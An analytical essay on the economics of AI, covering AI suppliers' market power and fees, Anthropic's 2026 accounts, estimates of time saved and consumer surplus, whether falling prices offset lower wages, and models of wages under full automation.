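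Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, build a model around this leak. Firms in one sector adopt AI from a foreign monopolist and stop employing unskilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down pay there. The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that every firm must pay to use AI at all. The change in the country's real income is the product of three factors:

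real income with AI ÷ real income without = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, F is a firm's fixed cost at home, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between competing products. The three factors are cheaper production, the loss of variety when fewer firms can afford to operate, and the change in national income before allowing for those two effects.

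Suppose households spend 30% of their budgets in the AI-using sector, the elasticity of substitution between firms' products (σ) is 4, AI lowers unit costs there by 20%, and the access fee adds a quarter to each firm's fixed cost. Cheaper production raises real income by 6.9%, and the loss of variety lowers it by 2.2%. The country is worse off if fees paid abroad and lower wages reduce its income by more than 4.4%. Cheap and useful AI can therefore make a country poorer, even though firms choose to adopt it.

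Athey and Scott Morton also find that displaced workers can suffer "double harm", losing when AI arrives and again when its price rises. In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, a higher AI price helps displaced workers. The results differ because the models treat AI adoption differently. If firms divide a kind of work between AI and people, a higher AI price sends some of it back to people. If a firm has handed the work entirely to AI and closed the department, a slightly higher price brings nobody back, but it raises consumer prices and sends more money abroad.

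Each description fits some firms. An insurer whose handlers still process some claims is close to Jackson and Kanik's assumption. Double harm becomes more likely as firms stop keeping staff who could take the work back. Even in Athey and Scott Morton's model the harm isn't certain, because unskilled workers may gain from higher fees if the rest of the economy needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

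The foreign supplier can charge only as much as keeps AI cheaper for firms than human workers. As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers' pay falls, which makes switching back to people more attractive and lowers the highest fee the supplier can charge. The supplier typically sets its fees at that limit. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the supplier will probably raise the other.

Competition between AI suppliers matters more for rich countries without a leading AI company than for the United States, where the profits at least stay in the country. These countries can bargain with, for example, access to their data or financial systems. They could lose that bargaining power if their firms forget how to do the work without AI.

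The model probably overstates how much money leaves the country. It assumes that all the fees go abroad, but a country whose pension funds own shares in the AI company gets some of the profit back, and an AI company that runs local data centres pays local workers and electricity suppliers.

### How much competition is there?

Anthropic's accounts, published in October and November 2026 before its listing, are some of the best evidence on how much of the gains a leading AI company keeps.

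| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter loss is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

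Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two costs. One was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about 8% of revenue. The other was $5.0 billion, or 29 cents of every dollar customers paid, for computing capacity under short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity bought years ahead. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

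A company that could charge $1.09 for something that costs it 10 cents would have a margin of about 90%. Anthropic's margins look much more like those of a company that has rivals and whose suppliers get a good part of the money.

But a company may also accept thin margins to dominate its market. Axios compares AI pricing to that of Amazon and Uber, which attracted customers with low prices and raised them later, and reports a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026. While this lasts, investors are paying for part of what AI companies' customers save, which shifts income away from capital, though the investors expect to get the money back.

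Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its annual revenue will have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recover that spending, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. If revenue doesn't grow that fast, the market could become less competitive. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

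Open-weight models limit what leading AI companies can charge. Suppose such a model also processes a claim for 10 cents but fails on 5 more claims in every 100 than the best model does, and a person has to redo each failure for $1.10. The extra failures cost an average of 5.5 cents per claim, so the best model's maker can charge at most that much above cost, keeping 5.5 cents of the saved dollar instead of 99. If each failure cost $10, as it might in legal or medical work, the maker could keep 50 cents. Leading AI companies are therefore likely to have the most power over prices where mistakes are expensive.

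Customers also seem able to switch, since firms in Ramp's data moved some of their use to cheaper models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed, and those it had a year earlier now spend about nine times what they did then. But that increase mostly reflects how quickly AI use has grown, and would be much the same whether customers stayed by choice or because switching was too hard. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the past year, and customers of that size can bargain for discounts.

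The evidence of market power is stronger elsewhere in the supply chain. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and to the incumbents that control phone operating systems, office software and business data. A single bottleneck can keep prices high for the final customer, even if every other stage is competitive. Funding for new rivals is also concentrated. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received 74% of all venture capital invested in February 2026.

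In late 2026, the market for AI is closer to competition than to monopoly, and the owners of scarce computing capacity are among the beneficiaries. Much less is known about the firms that use AI, because their accounts don't show how much AI saved them or how much of the saving they passed on to customers.

### Time saved and money earned

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, estimate that the time AI saves across 86 countries is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They used samples of a million conversations with Claude, the latest from February 2026. Anthropic had matched each conversation to a task in an official list of occupations and asked Claude to estimate how long the task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen scaled the results up to all AI assistants and valued each saved hour at the local wage for that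 occupation.

In the February sample, 4.3% of conversations were about modifying existing software. The economists assumed 800 million AI conversations a week worldwide, so about 34 million would be of this kind. If each saves 3.24 hours, valued at a US wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions used to scale it. Fan and Nguyen assumed that Claude has 200 million conversations a week and a quarter of the market, but other plausible assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

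The $2.7 trillion estimate looks too high for other reasons. It works out at about $65 per conversation, and the paper's figures imply that each Claude user has about ten or eleven conversations a week. A typical user would then be saving nearly $700 of work a week, or 17 hours at $40 an hour, which is hard to believe. Some conversations probably save no paid work. For instance, the estimate counts helping a student with coursework as saving 2.5 hours of work in education, even if no teacher would have given the help. However, the estimate also leaves out businesses that connect their own software directly to AI models, which lowers it.

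High-income countries account for 96% of the estimated value, which comes to 4.2% of GDP there and 0.1% of GDP in low-income countries. Fan and Nguyen also measure how the saved time is spread within each country, using an index that compares each occupation's share of the saved time with its share of jobs. The index is zero if time savings are proportional to jobs and close to 1 if nearly all the savings are in the best-paid occupations.

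| Country | Concentration index, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 |
| Kenya | 0.78 |
| India | 0.84 |
| Tanzania | 0.98 |

The index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries. Even in the United States, professionals make up 23% of workers but account for 84% of the time saved. AI use is spreading to other work, however. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It measures where AI saves time, but the people whose time it saves may not gain. A professional whose work takes half as long could end up with a shorter day, a bigger workload or no job.

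AI companies earn a small fraction of the estimated $2.7 trillion in value. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached roughly $100 billion by July 2026, which is under 4% of that estimate. If both figures were right and covered the same things, AI users would keep about 96 cents of each dollar of value, before counting the cost of checking AI's work.

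The two figures cover different things. The estimate of time saved includes assistants from Google and others, whose revenue isn't in Todd's count, but leaves out the direct business connections that bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. The estimate is for February, while the revenue figure is from July, after several months of very fast growth. Saved time also isn't the same as money, because an hour has a wage value whether or not anyone uses it to produce something.

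But even large errors would not close the gap. The two companies would be collecting half the value of the time saved only if that value were $200 billion, less than a thirteenth of the estimate. Their revenue is also only about 0.13% of the 86 countries' GDP, so payments to AI companies are still too small to have changed labour's share of national income by much.

Most of the value therefore stays with the people and firms that use AI, but Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or employers get it. The Danish workplace survey in late 2024 found no effect of chatbots on earnings, and most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Their employers got more work for the same pay. Whether that became profit or lower prices depends on how many competitors each employer has.

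## Could lower prices make up for lower wages?

If competing firms pass their savings from AI on to customers, lower wages could buy as much as before. Some technology leaders even predict that AI will make goods and services so cheap that falling pay will hardly matter. But lower prices can make up only for a fall in money wages, because real wages are already adjusted for prices. If a model predicts that AI will cut someone's real wage by 45%, that figure already includes the effect of cheaper goods.

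### The abundance argument

Sam Altman (2021) argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* that people can afford a good life either by getting more money or by paying lower prices. He expected AI to lower prices because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. In his example, if robots build a house on land you already own, using materials and solar power from the site, the house costs little more than the hire of the robots. Robots built by other robots will be cheap to hire. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades, much as computer chips have tended to double in power for the same price over about the same period. At that rate, something that costs $100 now would cost about $3 after ten years.

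Later claims go further. In *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*, Tangermann reports that Altman told a town hall in January 2026 that AI would be "massively deflationary". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that if AI makes wages crash, then "logically, necessarily" the prices of goods and services will crash to near zero, Futurism reports. In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

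Andreessen's conclusion doesn't follow, because prices cover more than wages. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of a product and wages fall to nothing, competition can cut the price by 60%. The price falls further only if machines, materials, energy or land also get cheaper, or if profits shrink. Altman's robots that build robots would lower the cost of machines, but they wouldn't increase the supply of land.

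Andreessen also weakened his own forecast when he told a podcast that a large percentage of US jobs are safe because their holders have licences, union protection or civil service status (Burleigh, 2025, *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*). If the law requires a doctor or lawyer to do the work, the price must include that person's pay and can't fall to a penny.

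### What would a household save?

A household's saving on the things it already buys depends on how much of its budget goes on things that AI makes cheaper:

fall in the cost of the old basket = share of spending affected × fall in price

If 30% of spending goes on things whose price falls by 90%, the same purchases cost 27% less, so take-home pay could fall by 27% and still cover them. If the share is 10%, pay could fall by only 9%, or by 10% if the price fell to zero. The affected share of the budget therefore matters much more than whether prices fall by 90% or 99%.

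Official US figures suggest that 10% is a much better estimate for AI assistants. The average household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). The table starts with the services that assistants could most plausibly replace, and each row adds more spending.

| What falls in price by 90% | Annual spending | Share of budget | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
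| Education, reading, medical services and miscellaneous items (such as legal and accounting fees) | $4,292 | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| The above and all entertainment | $8,376 | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| The above and health insurance | $12,686 | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| The above and eating out, childcare, cleaning, personal care, and car insurance and repairs | $24,613 | 30.1% | 27.0% |

Even the 10% row is generous, since the entertainment category includes pets and toys. To reach 30%, AI would have to make restaurant meals, haircuts and car repairs 90% cheaper, which would require capable robots. Leaving pension and social security contributions out of total spending, since most of them fall automatically when pay falls, would raise the 10% share only to about 12%.

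Bloch gives a similar answer in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, an optimistic piece of fiction. In the story, AI agents handle tax returns, insurance, travel bookings and house sales, and save a typical family $4,000 to $7,000 a year, or 5% to 9% of average spending in 2025.

The direct saving doesn't include the office work that goes into other products. A supermarket employs accountants, buyers and programmers, and shoppers pay for them in the price of food. Suppose AI could do office work that makes up a tenth of the cost of a household's other purchases, apart from shelter and pensions, and competition led firms to pass on a 90% saving on that work. The household's total saving would then rise from 9% to about 14%. There is some evidence of this effect. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill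 and Samuels found that industries that use AI more charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, so AI may not be the cause.

A fixed basket also understates the gain because people use more of what gets cheaper. Suppose a family buys one hour of tutoring a week for $40, and AI offers equally good tutoring for $4. With a fixed basket, the gain is $36 a week. But the family may now choose ten hours. If the value of each extra hour falls steadily from $40 to $4, the nine extra hours are worth about $162 more than they cost. The total gain is then about $198, more than five times the fixed-basket figure.

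Some uses of a technology don't exist until its price falls. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, notes that a transistor cost about $1 in 1965, when computers made sense for military calculations and corporate payrolls. Computers later became cheap enough for thermostats, greeting cards and disposable shipping tags. A basket of household purchases from 1965 contained no computers, so anyone using it to measure the gains from cheaper computing would have found almost none.

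The family with the tutor still spends $40 a week, so it has much more tutoring but no extra money for rent. It could free $36 by sticking to one hour, so the fixed-basket figure is still the better guide to how large a pay cut the family could take and still pay its other bills.

### What may not get cheaper

Shelter takes 21.5% of the average US budget, or $17,626 a year. Cheaper building would lower the price of new homes where land is plentiful, but in a crowded city much of the price is the land. Altman expected land to rise in value faster than before, and in *Three Observations* he wrote that the prices of luxury goods and land might rise even more dramatically than other prices fall. A 42% rise in the cost of shelter would cancel the 9% saving. Average spending on shelter rose 8% in 2025, though some of that may reflect people moving to better homes.

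Energy is another large part of household budgets, and AI uses a lot of it. US consumer electricity prices rose by 4.6% in the year to March 2026, partly because of data centres, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026).

Other things are expensive because they involve a person or because few people can have them. A robot might wash an elderly man as well as a carer does, but he may be paying partly for company. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas after deciding that hospitality brought in customers. A sea view or a seat at a cup final stays scarce however productive the economy becomes, and people who grow richer from AI will bid up its price.

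So far the AI boom has raised some prices. Goldman Sachs estimated that it added 0.3 percentage points to one main measure of US inflation over a year and 0.1 points to another, according to Fortune (2026). Data centres compete with households for memory chips, batteries and power. The price of consumer software, which AI should make cheaper, rose by a record 17% in the year to June 2026, according to the brokerage Charles Schwab. O'Trakoun (2026) points out in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that most of AI's effect on prices has been on what businesses buy, because businesses do most of the investing.

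These increases are weak evidence about long-run prices, since chip shortages can end. But for now, anyone whose pay has already suffered is still waiting for the lower prices. In April, Axios quoted a JPMorgan strategist who thought most companies had probably not yet saved much from the newest models, let alone passed the savings on to customers.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol asked why orchestras and theatres kept running out of money. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians could leave for better-paid work, so orchestras had to raise pay without getting more music for it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When some sectors become very productive, the others take a growing share of spending.

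Suppose a household buys ten units of software and ten hours of care. Each takes an hour of work and costs $20, so the bill is $400. Programmers then become ten times as productive, while pay stays at $20 an hour in both jobs. Software falls to $2 a unit, care still costs $20 an hour, and the same basket costs $220. Care's share of the bill has risen from 50% to 91%, although carers earn no more than before.

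The first tenfold improvement in software would save the household $180, but a second would save only $18. Once something takes up little of the budget, making it cheaper barely helps. Jones (2026) makes a similar argument about production in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He argues that computers can do some steps almost instantly but people still have to do others, and that growth speeds up a lot only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

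High productivity elsewhere also tends to create better substitutes for whatever stays expensive. Coey (2025) points out that recordings have replaced a good deal of live music, and that the incentive to invent such replacements is large. AI could similarly provide substitutes for tutoring and some medical advice. Coey concedes it is a stretch to think code could replace houses.

In the usual account of cost disease, care gets more expensive because carers could earn more elsewhere, and Danco describes this effect as a way of spreading wealth from the booming industries. If AI instead pushes office workers out of their jobs, many of them may look for work in care, and pay there may fall. Care would then get cheaper only because carers earned less, so households that buy it would gain at the carers' expense rather than from the abundance that Altman described.

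### What AI assistants are worth to their users

People also gain from things that don't lower any bill. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by surveying about 2,000 American users in March 2026. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI assistants for a month in return for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused each sum shows how much users value the assistants.

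| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the average monthly value per user multiplied by the number of users and by 12. According to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, it had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

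The average is eleven times the median because a minority of users value assistants very highly. About 12% refused even $500. The economists counted each of them at $500, which contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average. This could make the total too low, since some of these people might have refused $1,000 as well. But the question was hypothetical, and some people may have turned down $500 that they would accept if it were really offered. In some of the group's earlier experiments on free digital products, participants really did risk losing access (Brynjolfsson 2025).

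GDP misses most of this value because statisticians count products at the price people pay, and only a quarter of the users surveyed had a paid subscription. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports that the first estimate of the surplus, for 2024, was $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main AI companies. If someone stops paying a tax adviser $300 and uses a free assistant instead, measured spending on tax advice falls by $300 even if the advice is just as good.

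People can put that $300 towards the rent, but they can't spend most consumer surplus. Someone who enjoys asking an assistant about history may value it at $50 a month, but that enjoyment doesn't give them any more money for rent. Even if people could spend all $183 billion, it would equal only about 1.6% of US household spending. The surplus could also shrink if AI companies stopped subsidising free access. Half of users would give up their assistants if they were paid about $11 a month, so many of those who now use them for free would probably not pay $20.

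### Which households would gain most?

Cheap AI would save the most money for households that already pay for advice, tutoring or software. Suppose a self-employed couple own their home and spend 15% of their budget on an accountant, a tutor and design work. A 90% fall in those prices saves them 13.5% of their budget. A tenant who spends 3% on such things saves 2.7%, and if rent takes 40% of her budget, a 10% rent increase costs her 4%. The couple could absorb a 13% pay cut, but the tenant would be worse off even if her pay didn't change. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2026), a study of British shoppers, makes the general point that the same price changes can affect living standards very differently because richer and poorer households buy different things.

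People who couldn't afford a professional before may gain the most in other ways. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) mention help with medical bills, legal and financial decisions, and learning a new skill. Someone who successfully challenges a wrong $2,000 hospital bill saves money as well as getting advice, though this is rare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users' income had little to do with how much they valued assistants, so the benefit is a larger share of a poorer household's budget. The median user's benefit is about $137 a year, which is 0.4% of spending for the poorest fifth of US households and 0.1% for the richest fifth.

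Retired homeowners are well placed, because they benefit from lower prices and have no wages to lose. Office workers who rent are among the most exposed, because AI can do much of their work but can provide little of what they buy, including housing.

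## What happens to wages if AI can do every kind of work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, would leave displaced workers with no better task to move to. AGI doesn't exist yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

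In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) notes that many people expect full automation to lower wages, even though partial automation has greatly raised them. He argues that economic theory alone can't settle whether they are right. In one leading model wages can collapse, while in another workers as a group end up better off than they were without AI. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines for wages.

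### Automation races against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. This ranking differs from how hard people find the tasks. A computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground takes a machine far more computing than it seems to take a person. As computing improves, machines can do tasks that need more of it.

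In the model, making any product requires all the tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another. People can do any task, but machines can do only those below the current automation limit. On those tasks, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour.

Suppose there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour. If machines can do half the tasks, labour is scarce in the other half and wages are high. As machines take over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest and output grows. But once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%, people are no longer scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs. Some people then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone earns only what a unit of capital earns.

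The table uses the paper's equations to calculate this example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks. Output and the wage without automation are both set at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50% | 238 | 238 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 450 | 447 | 99% |
| 82% | 816 | 682 | 84% |
| 87% | 1,036 | 442 | 43% |
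| 90% | 1,097 | 159 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by 85%, while output keeps growing. Decades of rising pay are therefore weak evidence that further automation will also raise pay.

The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, wages would keep some of their advantage until machines could do 99% of tasks. In the model, automation makes labour less scarce, and investment makes it scarcer again. Once machines can do everything, investment no longer helps workers, because new machines compete with them in every task.

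### Three paths for wages

If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is always more complex work, wages depend on how fast machines shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Korinek, writing for the IMF in December 2023, noted that unlimited complexity fits economic experience since the Industrial Revolution. The argument for a limit is that the brain's computing power is finite.

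With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. The table shows the results of their formulas for different speeds of automation.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to what capital earns |

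Faster automation raises wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9%. Beyond that, investment can't keep up. The paper states that the labour share tends to 100% at rates between 9% and 18%, but this looks like a mistake. Output grows by 18% a year in that range and wages grow more slowly, so the share must tend to zero. At a rate of 12%, wages would double about every six years while workers' share of income fell towards zero.

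The growth rates are high because the model assumes that a unit of capital eventually produces half a unit of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units, capital would grow by 8% a year, and the two turning points would fall from 9% and 18% to 4% and 8%. Because the numbers depend on this assumption, the order of the three cases is more informative than the numbers.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios, each starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. They based their dates for AGI on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it was 5 to 20 years away.

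| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks only people can do falls by 1% a year | Grow by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

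In the last scenario, which has no AGI, wages collapse because automation outpaces investment, then recover once capital catches up. Under the paper's equations, the wage in the two AGI scenarios ends up about 64% below its starting level, although output is by then growing 18% a year.

The outlook for wages is worse if production depends on a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model, earning 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, workers earn no more than capital does. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so investment eventually becomes unprofitable while automation continues.

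Automated research has the opposite effect. If AI speeds up technical progress enough, each unit of capital keeps getting more productive, and wages rise with it even when people are no longer scarcer than machines. Korinek and Suh think this effect is plausible but expect scarce resources to limit it eventually. They don't model the two together.

A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, if automation is limited from year 14, wages grow steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all the output it could have had.

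### Pay measured in compute

Korinek and Suh study how wages change during the transition to AGI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies where wages settle once AGI exists and compute grows without limit. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work, which they do by controlling machines.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep growing unless there is more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy, doing science and keeping order are likely examples. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and, possibly, academic economics.

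AI ends up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using compute for it. From then on, people and compute add to output separately instead of making each other more productive.

Suppose a clinic visit takes one hour of care and one hour of paperwork. AI needs 4 units of compute to do an hour of care and 1 unit to do an hour of paperwork, so a visit produced by AI alone takes 5 units. The economy consists only of such clinics, and people can do either task and work 100 hours in total.

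With 1,000 units of compute, people should provide care, because each hour of it saves 4 units. Their 100 hours are worth 400 units, so the economy has the equivalent of 1,400 units and can produce 280 visits. (AI does the other 180 hours of care, which takes 720 units, and all 280 hours of paperwork.) The general result is:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to do people's work)

wage = A × compute needed to do the same work

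labour share = compute needed to do people's work ÷ (compute + compute needed to do people's work)

A, the output of one unit of compute, is one fifth of a visit here, so the wage is four fifths of a visit per hour. This result requires constant returns to scale, as Autor and Kausik's does.

| Stage | Visits | Hourly wage, in visits | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI can do only paperwork, 1,000 units of compute | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
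| AI can do both, 1,000 units | 280 | 0.8 | 29% |
| AI can do both, 10,000 units | 2,080 | 0.8 | 4% |
| AI can do both, 100,000 units | 20,080 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

In the last three rows, the labour share falls toward zero because output grows while the wage stays the same. In Autor and Kausik's calculation, wages fall toward zero along with the labour share because they hold capital per hour fixed.

Supplementary work can provide steady jobs, but its pay can't keep growing because the wage ceiling applies there too.

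Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily reduce what the wage buys. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for both tasks, the wage still buys 0.8 visits, because each unit of compute produces twice as much. If they halve it only for care, the wage falls to 0.67 visits. The real wage depends on how much compute AI needs to do a person's work compared with everything else, so AI progress lowers real wages most when it is fastest in the work people do best.

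### Better off than when?

Restrepo proves that average pay after AGI is at least as high as before. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced things the old way and earned the old wage. If average pay outside the zone were lower, the move would raise total output. That can't happen, because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

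The guarantee applies only to the average wage. If half the clinic workers could do only care and the other half only paperwork, carers would earn the equivalent of 0.8 visits an hour and clerks 0.2. The average would still be 0.5, the same as without AI, but the clerks would have lost 0.3 visits an hour, or 60% of that average.

The proof's starting point is also an economy with no compute at all, whereas today's economy is full of computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the clinic table, workers lose from that move. The wage is 1.0 when AI can do only paperwork and falls to 0.8 when AI can also provide care. Both are above the 0.5 that people earned without AI.

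The two models are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest. In Korinek and Suh's first table, the wage collapses to 100, its level with no automation. That no-automation wage is also the lowest average wage that Restrepo's proof allows. Workers in his model can earn more than this minimum because some tasks take more compute than others and people specialise in those. In Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital replaces a unit of labour equally well in every task, so workers gain nothing by specialising.

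How quickly pay changes depends on whether compute or AI's abilities limit adoption. If compute is scarce, firms introduce AI gradually, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, though some groups lose for a while. If compute is plentiful, firms adopt each new ability as soon as it appears. People whose work AI can't yet do earn a temporary premium, which they lose suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks.

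### How long until compute outweighs people?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, four billion workers would perform 4×10^25 to 4×10^27 operations a second. That is 40,000 to 4 million times the capacity of all the world's computers, which he puts at about 10^21.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would match that of the workers' brains after 12 to 17 years. By Restrepo's formula, workers would receive half of all income at that point and about 1% five years later.

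His starting figure is old, however. It comes from AI Impacts, which estimated about 4×10^21 for the first quarter of 2023 and counted only specialised chips. By January 2026, AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At roughly 10^15 operations a second per H100, that is about 1.5×10^22 in total. From there, parity takes 9 to 14 years if the total grows 2.5-fold a year, or 7 to 11 years if it triples every year, as it did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

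Better algorithms could shorten this much further. Thompson and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, or about threefold a year. If algorithms for running AI improved as fast and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, parity would come in 4 to 6 years.

These dates are based on the assumption that AI needs as much compute as a brain to do the same work, so they are not forecasts of AGI. Nobody knows whether AI will need a thousand times more compute or a thousand times less. The brain estimates also include every hour of the day, although people do paid work for about a quarter of the week at most.

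Growth in compute could also slow. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Power is another constraint. The Decoder puts the power needs of the January 2026 chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At the same efficiency, matching even the lower estimate of human brainpower would take about 27,000 gigawatts, more than seven times the world's average electricity output.

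Thompson and colleagues also doubted that AI would soon be able to do every task. They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was 16%, while the average person scored 62%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Their doubts about cost and power have held up better than their doubts about ability.

### Why comparative advantage guarantees a wage but not a living

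The best-known argument for optimism comes from the economist David Ricardo. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this to AI. A highly skilled person working on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, and AI used for one task is likewise unavailable for another. Human work therefore keeps some value as long as AI can be put to better use elsewhere.

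The argument is right that people would still earn a wage, and Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage gives its value. But the argument doesn't show that any kind of work will be left only to people. In *We Won't Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, Restrepo imagines AI making all the bread and people making all the wine. As compute grows, bread becomes abundant while the supply of wine stays fixed, so it becomes worthwhile to use some of the AI to make wine.

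Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. Suppose AI can produce 100 kg of grain or 50 translations in an hour, so it gives up 2 kg of grain for each translation. A person without land can grow 10 grams of grain an hour in pots, or produce a twentieth of a translation. If she translates, she can earn up to 100 grams an hour, ten times what she could grow. In eight hours she earns at most 800 grams, so if she needs a kilogram a day, she goes hungry despite a large gain from trade.

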